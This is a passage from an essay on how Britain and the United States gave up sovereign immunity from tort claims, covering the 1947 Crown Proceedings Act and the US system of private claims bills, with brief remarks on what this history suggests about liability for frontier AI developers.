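# How governments lost their immunity from lawsuits in Britain, the United States and India, and what this suggests about liability for frontier AI developers

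## What sovereign immunity is and what this history is asked to show

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody may sue a state in its own courts without its consent. British lawyers call it Crown immunity, "the Crown" being their name for the state and its government. For centuries, the rule meant that people injured by public employees had no right to compensation from the government. The United States gave up much of this protection by statute in 1946 and Britain in 1947. India never passed such a statute and left the change to its judges. All three countries had inherited the rule from English law, but they moved away from it in different ways and with different exceptions. Their histories bear on what has to happen before injured people get a dependable claim against a powerful institution, a question that has come up again with the companies that build advanced AI.

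In March 1947 William Jowitt, the Lord Chancellor (then both a cabinet minister and the head of the judiciary), opened the House of Lords debate on the bill that would end most of Crown immunity. He explained the need for it with two road accidents (Hansard, 1947). In the first, a reckless driver in a Post Office van runs somebody down. The victim could not sue the Post Office, which was then a government department, but could sue the driver. The Crown would conduct the driver's defence and, if he lost, pay the damages and costs. In the second, the vehicle is one of a string of Army lorries. The victim does not catch its number, and every driver is quite certain that it was not him. Because the victim could not name the driver, there was nobody to sue. If a haulage firm had owned the lorries, the victim would have needed to prove only that one of its drivers had been careless, not which one.

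Viscount Simon, a former Lord Chancellor, had described another gap a month earlier, also in Hansard (1947). A visitor who falls on a dark and dangerous staircase ordinarily sues the building's occupier, who has a duty to keep the place safe. Where the Crown was the occupier, the visitor had no remedy, because no individual official owed that duty and could be sued in the state's place.

### The legal terms

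Each of these people has suffered a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages (money) from whoever is responsible. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (2023), a legal overview written for the US Congress, describes two purposes of tort law, compensating the injured and deterring people from injuring others. Immunity prevents compensation and also weakens deterrence, since a government that never pays for bad driving has less reason to train its drivers.

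Most accident claims are for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to prove the carelessness as well as the injury. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply strict liability to only a few activities. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the examples of keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas.

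Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, even if the employer was not careless itself. The employer can escape liability if, for example, a driver had taken the van on what Jowitt called a "frolic of his own". Victims can therefore sue a defendant with money, which individual employees often lack, and they need not find out which employee was at fault. Crown immunity took away both advantages whenever the employer was the state.

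An immune defendant does not have to answer a claim, however careless its staff have been, whereas a defendant with a good defence answers the claim by showing the court that it owes nothing. A waiver is a law by which a state consents to be sued, usually with a list of exceptions. Much of the later argument in each country has been about those exceptions.

The immunity of one state in the courts of another is a separate doctrine with nearly the same name. *Crown Immunity After the End of Empire in Hong Kong and India* (Forsyth and Upadhyaya, 2013) traces the two to opposite roots. A foreign state's immunity belongs to international law and rests on the equality of sovereign states, while Crown immunity operates inside one country and rests on the inequality between ruler and ruled. The U.S. Supreme Court drew the same line in *Nevada v. Hall* (1979), after a University of Nevada employee,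 driving a state-owned car on official business, crashed into a family's car on a California highway. A California jury awarded $1,150,000, although Nevada law capped such awards at $25,000. The Supreme Court let the award stand because Nevada's power to decide who could sue it in Nevada did not extend to California's courts. The Court has since overruled that decision for suits against one American state in the courts of another. The distinction between the two immunities survives, and the reforms of 1946 and 1947 concerned a state's position in its own courts.

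### Two arguments for immunity, and the replies

Sovereign immunity began in feudal practice. A vassal could not sue his lord in the lord's own court, but he could go to the court of a higher lord. The king had no higher lord, so his vassals had no such court to go to. In *Nevada v. Hall*, the US Supreme Court treated this structure as the main source of the king's immunity and the maxim that the king can do no wrong as a secondary one. The feudal structure explains why a medieval king was immune but not why a modern government that delivers parcels and runs lorries should be, so defenders of the rule have had to find other grounds.

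The more philosophical ground for immunity starts from what a legal right is. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic statement in *Kawananakoa v. Polyblank* (1907), a Supreme Court case about mortgaged land in Hawaii. He reasoned that a lawsuit presupposes a defendant who is subject to the law the plaintiff relies on, but the state makes that law and can change it at will. There can therefore be "no legal right as against the authority that makes the law" unless the state chooses to grant one. Holmes presented this as a matter of logic rather than royal dignity, and cited Hobbes and Bodin, the early modern theorists of sovereignty. Bodin argued that a person can receive law from somebody else but cannot, in the nature of things, give law to himself.

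One reply is that Holmes's argument concerns the lawmaker, while the people who cause accidents, like the driver of the Post Office van, are employees whom the law binds like anybody else. The Supreme Court had said much the same in *United States v. Lee* (1882), a dispute over the Arlington estate, which federal troops had occupied during the Civil War. According to Sisk's *A Primer on the Doctrine of Federal Sovereign Immunity* (2005), Justice Samuel Miller's majority opinion held that every federal official, however senior, owes his position to the law and has to obey it. Another reply is that a legislature's power to repeal a rule does not free anybody from the rule while it stands. Holmes's premise therefore shows that a legislature could abolish the right to sue the state, but not that judges should assume the right never existed.

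Modern defenders of immunity have mostly replaced the logical argument with a democratic one. Krent (1992), in *Reconceptualizing Sovereign Immunity*, defends immunity as a protection for policy made by elected majorities and puts no weight on tradition. On this view, the legislature should decide when a private complaint prevails over a public programme, because it answers to voters. Sisk sees the dispute as one about trust. Opponents of immunity trust judges to hold back where they should, while its defenders trust politicians to consent to suit where they should. Chemerinsky (2001), in *Against Sovereign Immunity*, rejects the claim that elected government needs the doctrine, which he calls an anachronism derived from royal prerogatives and at odds with the constitutional guarantee of due process. Krent's democratic defence is stronger than the logical one, but Sisk reports that Krent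 thinks the case for immunity is weakest where government activity is mundane and involves no policy. Driving a lorry is a clear example. If legislatures reason as Krent does, we should expect them to give up immunity for road accidents early and keep it longest for policy decisions.

The other ground is practical. Lawsuits cost public money and interfere with public work. In *The Siren*, a Supreme Court decision of the 1860s, Justice Stephen Field argued that if every citizen could sue the government, litigants would control the means it needs to do its job, and public safety would suffer. In 1949, in a case about a contract for surplus coal that Sisk describes, the Court said that no plaintiff in a property or contract dispute may have the government "stopped in its tracks". Lawsuits can also weaken the legislature's control of spending. If a legislature must approve all spending, a judge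 who orders the treasury to pay is spending money that the legislature has not voted. *The Appropriations Power and Sovereign Immunity*, a 2009 article by Paul Figley and Jay Tidmarsh, looks for the roots of the modern doctrine in the political and fiscal history of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and argues that the common-law approach had ended by the early 1700s. The Congressional Research Service adds that officials who fear large awards may choose what reduces the government's exposure over what serves the public.

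Miller answered in *Lee* that the danger to forts and warships was "imaginary", since owners had recovered property from the military through the courts before without disaster. For accident claims, a more useful and narrower reply is that damages are paid afterwards and do not stop the government from acting. Even the 1949 decision acknowledged that damages claims might not interfere much with the government's work. The payments have also been small relative to the federal budget. The Congressional Research Service counts about $525 million in payments under the 1946 Act in fiscal year 2022, when the federal government spent more than $6 trillion. Because the Act has many exceptions, this figure shows that a limited waiver is affordable but is little guide to the cost of an unlimited one.

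The argument from public money also leaves out the fact that the accident has a cost whether or not the state pays it. Immunity leaves all of that cost with the person the lorry hit, while liability would spread it over millions of taxpayers. In 1788 an English court openly defended leaving it with the victim, in terms few defenders of immunity would use now. Armstrong and Cockrill's *The Federal Tort Claims Bill*, a 1942 article supporting the American reform, quotes the court's view that it is better for an individual to suffer than for the public to be inconvenienced.

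### Substitute remedies

Governments that refused to be sued often paid anyway. A substitute remedy is any route to payment that leaves the immunity in place. The injured person might sue the official, and the government would quietly pay the judgment, as with the Post Office van. The legislature might pass a special act to compensate one named person, or a department might pay as a favour.

In all these routes, the claimant depends on somebody's discretion. Jowitt told the Lords that the Crown alone decided whether to stand behind a particular driver, and that no court could look into its decision. Armstrong and Cockrill thought the special act unfair to both the claimant and the government.

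Substitute remedies can either delay reform or encourage it. A scheme that pays most victims of ordinary accidents leaves fewer people likely to complain and gives ministers an answer to calls for reform. In 1942 a member of Parliament asked the British Attorney-General, Donald Somervell, whether the government would now legislate to make the Crown liable for its servants' torts. According to Hansard, Somervell replied that there must be some misapprehension, since the Crown's invariable practice was to accept the same liabilities for its drivers as a private employer would bear. But a scheme that takes up much of its administrators' time gives them a reason to want reform that has little to do with how badly anyone is hurt.

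### What to ask of each country

The obvious hypothesis about how immunity ended is that harm piled up until legislatures could no longer ignore it. Testing this means asking the same questions about each country. Who was harmed, and what substitute remedy did they have? Who pressed for change, and who resisted? What was the trigger, meaning the event that moved a stalled reform to enactment, as distinct from the underlying causes? How long was the lag, meaning the number of years from the first official reform proposal to the law that carried it out? Which kinds of harm did the new law exempt?

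The questions about trigger and lag are the main tests of whether accumulated harm drives reform. If it does, the trigger should usually be an injury or a run of injuries, and more harm should mean a shorter lag. A reform that passed because a court had closed off a convenient workaround, or because legislators were tired of handling claims, would count against this explanation, as would a large disaster that led to no reform. The exemptions are a further check because they show whose injuries did not persuade the legislature to act and whose objections succeeded. India fits this scheme awkwardly because it has only a series of court decisions and no statute from which to measure a lag. It is still worth including, since a study confined to countries that legislated would miss how governments can lose immunity through the courts.

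Three countries are a small sample, and they are not independent, because they share a legal inheritance and their reformers borrowed from abroad. Jowitt, for example, assured the Lords that Australia and South Africa already had acts similar to his bill and that these had worked well. The nuclear power and chemical industries offer a partial check, because the defendants there were private companies and the argument about sovereignty does not apply.

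Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no immunity, and people can already sue them. Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that the general duty to take reasonable care covers these companies by default, with no new statute. Any comparison with the Crown before 1947 is therefore about practical obstacles to recovering damages, some of which are similar. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. She is in something like the position of the person who did not catch the lorry's number, except that no rule bars her from court. Ability to pay is a difference between the two cases. The state could pay almost any judgment but nobody could sue it, whereas a large enough catastrophe could leave an AI company owing far more than it has.

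## Britain: how the Crown became liable in 1947

Before 1947 the British government had substitutes for lawsuits against the Crown in nearly every kind of claim. A person with a good case usually got paid, but only because the Crown chose to allow it. In 1927 an official committee drafted a bill to replace these arrangements, but ministers did not act on it for twenty years, until judges ruled that one of the substitutes was legally invalid.

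### How claims worked before 1947

A supplier whom a government department had not paid could use a petition of right, which asked the monarch for permission to take the claim to court. The procedure dated from the sixteenth century, and an Act of 1860 simplified it. The claimant left the petition with the Home Secretary, and the Attorney-General (the government's chief legal adviser) considered it. The monarch then gave permission, known as the fiat, by endorsing the petition with the words "Let right be done". Claimants could use the petition for breach of contract and to recover land, goods or money that had come into the Crown's possession.

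Attorneys-General almost always recommended the fiat. In his 1948 article *The Crown Proceedings Act, 1947*, Thomas Barnes quotes a judge of the 1880s who said that the Crown granted it "whenever there is a shadow of claim". Barnes was the Treasury Solicitor, who ran much of the government's litigation, and he had a large part in preparing the 1947 Act. Jowitt, a former Attorney-General, told the Lords, according to Hansard, that he knew of no refusals except of claims so misconceived that a judge would have dismissed them at greater cost to the claimant. The remaining objection, which the Labour MP Moss Turner-Samuels raised in the debate of 4 July 1947 (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1947), was that in principle one party to a lawsuit should not decide whether it could begin.

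The petition of right did not help victims of torts, even when the Crown was clearly at fault. In 1834 Crown officers had workmen burn a large pile of Exchequer tallies, notched sticks once used as receipts, in the stoves that heated the House of Lords. The fire spread and destroyed both Houses of Parliament, along with the furniture of the Speaker of the House of Commons, who lived in the palace. After leaving office, the Speaker sued for the value of his furniture, alleging negligence by the Crown's servants, and lost. Viscount Maugham, a former Lord Chancellor, told this story in the Lords debate of March 1947 and called the lawsuit the leading modern case on the subject.

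Immunity protected the Crown but not its servants, as Reed and Burrows (2025) explain in the UK Supreme Court judgment *X v Lord Advocate*. In principle the Speaker could have sued the workmen, but they could hardly have paid for his furniture. By the twentieth century the Crown usually paid the damages for its officials, which largely removed that difficulty. Barnes wrote that the Crown "invariably" paid when the official had been doing his job, but Hartley Shawcross, the Attorney-General who took the bill through the Commons, said that it normally paid and that he did not think it always had.

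The Crown's power to decide for itself whether an official had been on duty became contentious during the Second World War. After a road accident involving an Army vehicle, for example, it could decide that the driver had been off duty, taking his girlfriend for a drive. Viscount Simon, the wartime Lord Chancellor, persuaded the armed services to refer each such question to a King's Counsel, a senior barrister, who would report whether a private employer would have been liable. If so, the victim could sue the soldier and the Crown would pay. The victim had no right to any part of this arrangement, which took two stages to reach the result that vicarious liability gives in one.

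When there was no official to sue, as with the visitor on the dark staircase, the department named someone as a "nominated defendant". The claimant sued him, and the Crown's lawyers did not dispute that he had been in charge of the place where the accident happened. The court could then decide whether the place had been reasonably safe, and the Crown paid if the claimant won.

An Act of 1919 made the Minister of Transport responsible for the wrongs of his officers, much as a private employer would be. Barnes mentions this as the only statutory exception to the rule that nobody could sue the Crown in tort, so departments with doubts about Crown liability already had a working example of it.

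### A committee, a draft bill and twenty years of delay

In 1828 Henry Brougham, a barrister who became Lord Chancellor two years later, introduced a motion in the House of Commons calling for equality between Crown and subject. The motion did not change the law in Britain, but New South Wales changed its own law ninety years before England did, according to the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Proceedings by and against the Crown* (1975).

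Barnes thought that the old rules caused little serious difficulty until the early twentieth century. During and after the First World War, government departments took on many trading activities, and the lawyers and businessmen who dealt with them wanted to be able to sue them as they could a private firm. The legal profession campaigned for change, with the support of the government's own law officers. In 1921 the Lord Chancellor, the Earl of Birkenhead, appointed a committee of twenty-four under Gordon Hewart, soon to be Lord Chief Justice. The committee was to consider the Crown's position in litigation and propose any changes that seemed "advisable and feasible".

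The members could not agree on whether the Crown should be liable in tort at all. In 1924 Viscount Haldane, Lord Chancellor in the first Labour government, told them to stop debating, assume that reform was desirable and feasible, and write a bill. They took another three years. Jowitt joked in 1947 that any one member, working alone, could have produced a better bill in six months.

Haldane's instruction led to a draft bill, but it also meant that the committee never decided the main question. Henry Slesser, a Labour MP who had sat on the committee, tried to introduce the bill himself in December 1928. He acknowledged then that the members had been "unable or disinclined" to reach a final view on how far the Crown should keep its special position (Hansard, 1928). Opponents inside the government could therefore criticise the draft without having to answer an official finding.

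The opposition came mainly from the Admiralty and from Viscount Hailsham, a former member of the committee who became Lord Chancellor in 1928. Accounts of their reasons differ, and Shawcross called the episode obscure. Jowitt, who became Attorney-General in 1929 and found the bill waiting, recalled that the official draftsmen thought it badly constructed and that the Service Departments, which ran the armed forces, had "great misgivings". Some distinguished Opposition lawyers had even greater misgivings. Lord Schuster, who had chaired the drafting subcommittee, remembered a fear that Parliament would amend the clauses protecting the Post Office and the government's documents, which he considered the minimum the administration could accept. Lord Simonds, another member, was surprised to hear in 1947 that anybody had found fault with the bill, because no criticism had ever reached the committee.

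The departments' reluctance explains the twenty years of delay better than bad drafting does, since a government that wanted the reform could have had the bill redrafted, as Jowitt eventually did. It would also explain why Schuster's side were afraid to let the bill into Parliament. The departments would accept liability only if they kept their protections, and nobody could promise that MPs would preserve them.

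Support outside the government was respectable but rather narrow, coming from lawyers and from people who did business with the state or whose ships might collide with its ships. Slesser listed the Law Society, the Bar Council, the City of London Solicitors' Company, the Corporation of the City of London, two chambers-of-commerce bodies and the Liverpool Steamship Owners' Association. He mentioned no organisation that represented accident victims. Slesser got leave to introduce his bill, but it went no further. According to Turner-Samuels, the Attorney-General of the day had also promised a bill limited to the uncontroversial parts, but the government did not keep the promise. In 1933 Parliament changed the rules in the Crown's favour, letting it sue for its debts in the county courts, the cheaper local courts, where nobody could bring a claim against the Crown until 1948.

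### How the judges broke the nominated defendant

The first case to reach the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, was *Adams v Naylor* in 1946. Children had been hurt in a derelict minefield. Jowitt later gave Parliament a similar example, in which shifting sand dunes had buried the fences and warning notices and no one could say who was responsible. In *Adams*, the claim was against an army officer whom the authorities had nominated only because there had to be a defendant. The judges disapproved of this practice and refused to accept it. Simon, who said he was largely responsible for the ruling, explained in the 1947 debate that nobody can be liable for negligence without proof that he was negligent.

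The Court of Appeal applied this reasoning a few months later in *Royster v. Cavey* (1946, Lloyd's Law Reports). A worker at a Royal Ordnance Factory, one of the state's munitions plants, had fallen into an unlit trench there. The Treasury Solicitor nominated the factory's superintendent as defendant, and the worker sued him in a county court for negligence and breach of the Factories Act 1937. The judge dismissed the claim because the worker had proved neither. On appeal, it emerged that the superintendent did not occupy the factory and owed the worker no duty.

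The government's lawyers had been willing not to raise that point, but the judges in *Royster v Cavey* would not ignore it, because the court would be giving judgment against a man everyone involved knew was not liable. Lord Justice Bucknill held that the court could not do this, which ended the appeal. One of the other two judges was Donald Somervell, who as Attorney-General had given MPs the 1942 assurance about the Crown's drivers. That kind of assurance depended on courts being willing to hear such cases, and he had now joined a decision that courts could not hear them.

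Few claimants were affected. In a parliamentary answer in Hansard's *Proceedings against Crown* (1946), the Attorney-General counted about 50 cases that were pending when the Lords ruled and about 72 new claims since then. The government settled some claims, offered arbitration for others, and promised to help claimants' solicitors find an official who really was liable, where there was one (*Proceedings against Crown*, 1946). But the claimants had lost the chance of a court hearing, which the Crown had been able to offer them only while judges cooperated.

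MPs pressed the government at once. In October 1946 one asked in the Commons whether ministers would now bring in a Crown Proceedings Bill early, since departments could no longer put up "dummy defendants" (Hansard, 1946). Shawcross replied that this did not accurately describe the practice. After the ordnance worker's case at least five MPs submitted questions, and one said the matter was urgent because injured workers could not continue their claims.

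Simon and Simonds, who both heard the minefield case, were also members of the legislature, and Simonds had helped to draft the 1927 bill. Their speeches do not show whether they hoped to force the government to act, but they did help afterwards. When the new bill appeared in February 1947, Simon met the available Law Lords in private to go through it before the debate, then wrote to Jowitt promising their united support.

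### Why the bill passed in 1947

Reed and Burrows treat the failings of the nominated defendant as the cause of the Act. Shawcross gave the judges a smaller role. He told the Commons that Labour had gone back to the 1921 committee's report when it took office in 1945, and that the Lords' ruling then turned "consideration" into "active consideration". Both accounts treat the ruling as the trigger, but in Shawcross's the government was already inclined to act. A similar ruling in 1930 might have led to another committee rather than an Act.

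Jowitt's colleagues wanted the bill but nearly failed to find time for it. They would not spare him any of the official draftsmen, who were overwhelmed by Labour's other legislation, so he recruited a former draftsman who had gone back to private practice. Barnes, meanwhile, worked to persuade the reluctant departments, whose agreement required concessions. Jowitt openly told the Lords that the Service Departments had "compelled" him to accept certain protective clauses, including one that barred most injury claims between members of the armed forces. He introduced the bill on 13 February 1947, and it became law on 31 July, twenty years after the committee's draft.

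Three other pressures pushed the government towards reform, but none explains the timing as well as the ruling does. The broadest was the growth of the state. A government that employs more people, drives more vehicles and occupies more buildings will injure more of the public. Slesser had predicted in 1928 that the extension of national services would eventually force a change, and nearly every speaker in 1947 made a similar argument. This was a good reason for the reform, but the state had been growing since before the 1921 committee met, so it doesn't explain well why the reform took until 1947.

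Trade unions worried that the Crown's immunity would extend to the industries that Labour was nationalising, so that miners who could sue a colliery company would lose that right once the state owned the colliery. In law the fear was largely misplaced, because the government was handing these industries to public bodies separate from the Crown. According to Hansard, a Labour MP told the Commons in the July debate that he had met many lawyers who believed miners had become civil servants, which he called a widespread fallacy. The fear could still influence the government, which had close ties to the unions, and Turner-Samuels said that the Trades Union Congress had been pressing for the change for years. The unions also had a real grievance about the workplaces that the Crown ran directly, as the ordnance worker's fall had just shown.

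Labour also had a political motive. It was taking on new powers in government, and the bill let it show that it would answer for their use. Its opponents were accusing it of leading the country down the road to serfdom, a phrase from Friedrich Hayek's 1944 attack on economic planning. Jowitt teasingly borrowed the slogan when he presented the bill as a way to stop the state from crushing "the little man". The Conservatives agreed with the bill's principles, and one of their MPs welcomed it as an exception to a "melancholy procession" of Labour measures. Jowitt needed this consensus, and he warned the Lords that it would destroy the bill's chances if anyone came to regard it as controversial.

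### Did accumulated harm bring the reform?

On 4 July 1947, asking the Commons to pass the bill, Shawcross explained why governments had left the subject alone since 1927. One reason, he said, was that ministers had rightly felt that "in practice, no great injustice was being done". The Attorney-General normally gave the fiat, the Crown normally paid damages for its servants, and nominated defendants dealt with most of the remaining cases. He accepted that there might have been occasional injustices and that the complications might have put some people off claiming. Barnes agreed that these devices had removed most of the substantial grievance.

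These two men had the best view of the claims, but also the most reason to think that the government had handled them well. Others in the debate disagreed. An MP who welcomed the bill on his party's behalf thought that Shawcross had underestimated the hardship, and Turner-Samuels reported that Court of Appeal judges had recently called the position a crying evil. Neither side had a count of the people who gave up or never reached a solicitor. The only figure offered was the 122 or so claims caught by the Lords' ruling. It covers only the government's cases with that particular difficulty, so it is little help in estimating how many people immunity had harmed.

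Even so, Shawcross's statement fits poorly with the idea that injuries piled up until Parliament gave way. A minister asking for a reform has good reason to emphasize the harm it will cure, but he played it down. If the scale of the damage moved legislators, the fire of 1834 should have moved them, since it burned down their own building and ruined one of their own officers, who then lost in court on this point. Yet the rule lasted until 1947, 113 years after the fire. The events of 1946 made nobody's injuries worse, but they left the government's lawyers with a stack of claims that they were willing to have tried and no lawful way to try them.

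Harm did contribute, through the kind of accident that the war produced. Jowitt's examples of claims that could not reach a court included the convoy of Army lorries, the minefield, soldiers alleged to have set fire to hayricks with flame-throwers, and a bomb that exploded among materials a contractor had taken away. All of them involved the armed forces, and nobody could name the person at fault. Simon pointed to cases like these and said that people had increasingly appreciated the acute need for the bill in quite recent times. The war therefore produced more of the cases that the substitute remedies handled worst, and one of these cases led to the ruling that prompted reform. This claim is narrower than the accumulated-harm hypothesis, and the British evidence supports it better.

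### What the Act changed

The Act came into force on 1 January 1948 and covered wrongs committed since 13 February 1947, the day Jowitt introduced the bill. Section 1 let claimants sue without the fiat on claims that had previously needed a petition of right. This change was so hard to find in the original bill that several peers thought the bill covered only torts, so Jowitt moved the change to the front.

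Section 2 made the Crown liable in tort as if it were "a private person of full age and capacity". It did this under three heads:

- wrongs committed by the Crown's servants or agents, which covers the Post Office van and the lorry whose number nobody caught;
- breaches of the duties that an employer owes to its own workers;
- breaches of the duties that go with owning or occupying property, which covers the visitor who falls on a dark staircase.

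Barnes explained that a single sentence making the Crown liable in tort would not have been enough, because much of what a government does has no private equivalent and a court would often have had nothing to compare it with. The drafters therefore tied the Crown's liability to that of other people. Under the first head, the Crown is liable for a servant's act only if the claimant could also have sued the servant, so the old claim against the servant became a test for the new claim against the Crown. Where a statute imposes a duty, the Crown is liable for breaking it only if the duty also binds people outside government. An ordnance worker could therefore rely on the Factories Act. A parent could not sue over the Minister of Education's failure to promote education, a general duty for which Barnes thought the minister should answer to Parliament.

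Other limits followed from what counted as the Crown. The Act excluded anything done in a judicial role, and it covered only officers whom the Crown appointed and paid from central funds, which left out the police. Reed and Burrows read it as covering only the work of the United Kingdom government and, after later legislation, the Scottish government. They give the example of a British military base in West Germany that was alleged to be a nuisance, for which the Act gave no claim against the Crown.

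Suing the Crown also remained different from suing a company. A court could not order the Crown to do something or stop doing it, but could only declare the parties' rights. A successful claimant could not have government property seized to pay the debt, though the department had a legal duty to pay. The most contested difference concerned evidence. For the first time a court could order the Crown to disclose documents, but a minister could withhold any document, and even conceal that it existed, if he thought disclosure would injure the public interest. An MP from Northern Ireland proposed that a judge should examine the disputed document in private and decide. Shawcross replied to criticism of this sort that judges themselves had said they were not equipped to do this. Jowitt gave his word that ministers would take these decisions seriously, so on this point claimants again had to rely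 on the Crown's good faith.

### The Post Office exemption

The Post Office was the government department most people dealt with most often, and section 9 kept it largely immune. Nobody could sue the Crown over what its staff did with a letter, a telegram or a telephone call, and only the Crown could sue the staff. Simon pointed out that if he watched the local postmaster throwing his letters on the fire, he would have no claim against anybody.

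Shawcross defended this with the example of a letter containing news of market prices. If it arrived late, the addressee might claim that he would have made a fortune on the Stock Exchange, and the Post Office could not check either the contents or the lost profit. A private carrier could limit its liability by contract, but the Post Office had no contract with the people who posted letters and no right to refuse them. Barnes added that the courts had accepted much the same distinction since 1778.

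Turner-Samuels was not persuaded. He argued that a man who accepts a job by letter loses the job if the letter goes astray, and that the Post Office knows no more about the contents of a registered packet than of an ordinary one. Yet the same section made the Crown liable for registered inland packets, with limits on compensation. An award could not exceed the packet's market value, excluding the value of any message inside, or the maximum fixed by the registration fee. Within those limits, a claim was easier to win than an ordinary negligence case, because the court would presume that the Post Office was at fault unless the Crown showed otherwise. The Act could have covered ordinary letters in the same way, with a very low limit, which suggests that the number of possible claims worried the Post Office at least as much as the difficulty of valuing them.

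The exemption fits badly with Krent's view that the case for immunity is weakest for mundane work, since delivering letters is mundane. It fits much better with what Jowitt and Schuster said about bargaining with departments. The people who lost out were scattered, and most had lost very little. But MPs did notice the exemption, because everybody posts letters. When the Commons debated the bill clause by clause a week later, members spent 8,337 words on the Post Office clause and 940 on the clause that ended centuries of immunity in tort, according to the word counts in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 11 July 1947*. The exemption still passed, and lasted until Parliament replaced it in the Post Office Act 1969.

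## United States: how Congress gave up its immunity in 1946

Before 1946 an American who wanted the federal government to pay for an accident usually had to ask Congress, because the country had no monarch to petition and only Congress could waive the government's immunity. The victim had to find a member willing to introduce a private bill, which applies only to a named person or organisation. Both houses had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. Private bills made work for legislators, who also had the power to change the system, whereas Britain's substitutes for a lawsuit made work for ministers and government lawyers.

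### One man's claim

In February 1813, during a war with Britain, American troops took over William Baker's house at Sacketts Harbor, New York, and turned it into a barracks for four companies of militia. They stayed for more than two months. Two officers and a local man then inspected the house and put the damage at $252.32. *Private Claims and Private Legislation in the Records of the U.S. Congress* (Schamel, 1995) reports that Baker sent the commanding officer a bill, the War Department replied that no law allowed it to pay for such damage, and Baker wrote the money off.

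Nineteen years later Baker learned that he could petition Congress. The House of Representatives sent his petition to its Committee on Claims, which asked a government auditor why the War Department had not paid. The only reason he gave was that the department thought it had no authority to pay. The committee could not see why the department should refuse to pay for the damage when it would have paid rent for the house, so the committee recommended a bill. The House did not pass the bill. Baker petitioned again two years later, both houses passed a new bill, and it became law on 17 February 1836, 23 years after the soldiers moved in.

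Another of Baker's claims failed. In 1814 he had sent a boatload of food to Oswego. According to his witnesses, an American officer commandeered the boat and had the food unloaded on the riverbank, where the British took it. The committee wanted firmer proof. One of its members, Rufus McIntire, added that he had commanded the troops at the ferry that day and that, as far as he knew, no officer had taken a boat to cross the river. McIntire may well have been right, but no court would have let him both judge the claim and testify against it.

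Congress had inherited this way of handling claims from England. *The History of Claims Against the United States* (Shimomura, 1985) explains that members of the seventeenth-century House of Commons used surplus public money to pay their constituents' claims. The Commons stopped this in 1706 by resolving to consider requests for money only if the Crown recommended them. By then the colonial assemblies had copied the practice, and they kept it. American claimants therefore came to depend on legislators, while British claimants depended on ministers.

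The system worked badly for most people who used it. In 1848 the Committee on Claims reported that private claimants had sent the House 16,573 petitions over the previous ten years, and that 910 of them, about one in eighteen, had led to bills that passed both houses. The committee admitted that Congress also paid many unjust claims because nobody appeared for the government to question the evidence. Claimants who lost could try again with a different committee or in the next Congress. John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving in the House, wrote in his diary in 1832 that private business took up half of Congress's time and that there was "no common rule of justice for any two of the cases".

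### Why contract claims reached the courts first

Congress first tried to hand off this work in 1855. Some senators wanted courts to decide claims against the government, while others wanted a board that would only advise Congress. They compromised on the Court of Claims, which took claims based on contracts, federal statutes and regulations. Its judges heard evidence, and a lawyer represented the government, but each decision went to Congress for approval. The House then voted, 78 to 62, against a procedure that would have approved the decisions more or less automatically, so its committees went over the same cases again. Shimomura reports that the court awarded $529,000 between 1855 and 1860 and that Congress had paid only about half of it.

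The Civil War brought many more claims. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln asked Congress to make the court's judgments final, saying it was "as much the duty of Government to render prompt justice against itself" as to provide justice between private individuals. Congress did so in 1863, after the Vice-President broke a 20–20 tie in the Senate on a motion to remove finality from the bill.

The House version of this bill would have covered every claim for which the government would be liable if it were an ordinary defendant, so accident victims could have used the court too. Senator Lyman Trumbull, who was steering the bill through the Senate, agreed to limit the court to the kinds of claim it already heard. Shimomura thinks he did this to keep a bare majority in favor of making the court's judgments final. If so, Congress left out tort claims in 1863 partly to secure binding judgments on contracts.

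Much the same thing happened in 1887, when the House passed a bill by John Randolph Tucker of Virginia that would have let people sue the United States wherever they could have sued a private individual. The Senate took out torts. The compromise, known as the Tucker Act, opened the courts to nearly all other legal claims for money against the government, including tax refunds, officials' pay and compensation for property taken for public use. It applied only "in cases not sounding in tort", meaning cases not based on a tort.

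Senators who resisted the courts argued mainly that judges would gain control of the Treasury. That worry applies to any kind of claim, but it is easier to set aside for contracts, because the government chooses its contracts and knows roughly what they will cost, whereas any of its employees can cause an accident at any time. The Treasury was also already settling routine contract claims. And an unpaid supplier can refuse to deal with the government again, while a pedestrian knocked down by a mail wagon has no similar leverage. These differences probably explain why contract and tort claims were treated differently better than any legal theory does. In 1868 the Supreme Court simply said that Congress had "wisely reserved" tort claims for its own decision.

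Armstrong and Cockrill pointed out in 1942 that the distinction had a perverse result. Because the courts would not let an injured person recast a tort as a breach of contract, the more wantonly a federal employee behaved, the less likely the government was to have to pay.

### Ships, patents and small claims

Congress did allow tort claims where it saw a particular need. The Federal Judicial Center's *Tort Claims Against the United States*, a history by the federal courts' research agency, lists several of these exceptions. In 1910 Congress let patent owners seek compensation for the government's unlicensed use of their inventions. Acts of 1920 and 1925 let people sue in the ordinary federal courts when a ship the government owned or operated caused damage at sea. Somebody whose car collided with a government lorry still could not go to court. Shipping was ahead of road traffic in Britain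 too, where steamship owners were among the supporters of the 1927 draft.

Congress let government departments handle some smaller claims. Under the Small Tort Claims Act of 1922, they could decide claims of up to $1,000 for property damage caused by negligent employees, although Congress still had to vote the money. Most such schemes excluded personal injury. In 1936, however, Congress let the Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, consider claims for the injury or death of foreigners abroad. Hull wanted to pay Chinese claimants to improve relations with China. Foreigners injured abroad by American officials thus had an administrative remedy that most Americans injured at home lacked.

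### Roosevelt's arithmetic

On 14 January 1942, five weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to stop spending its time on private claims. Roosevelt (1942), in *Message to Congress on Private Claims Bills and Bridges*, gave these figures:

- members had introduced almost 6,300 private claim bills in the previous three Congresses, and less than 20 percent had become law;
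- private claim bills made up a third of all the bills he had vetoed in that time;
- considering these bills cost about $125,000 per Congress, not counting members' salaries;
- printing the unsuccessful ones cost almost $19,000 per Congress;
- passing a single bill cost almost $200.

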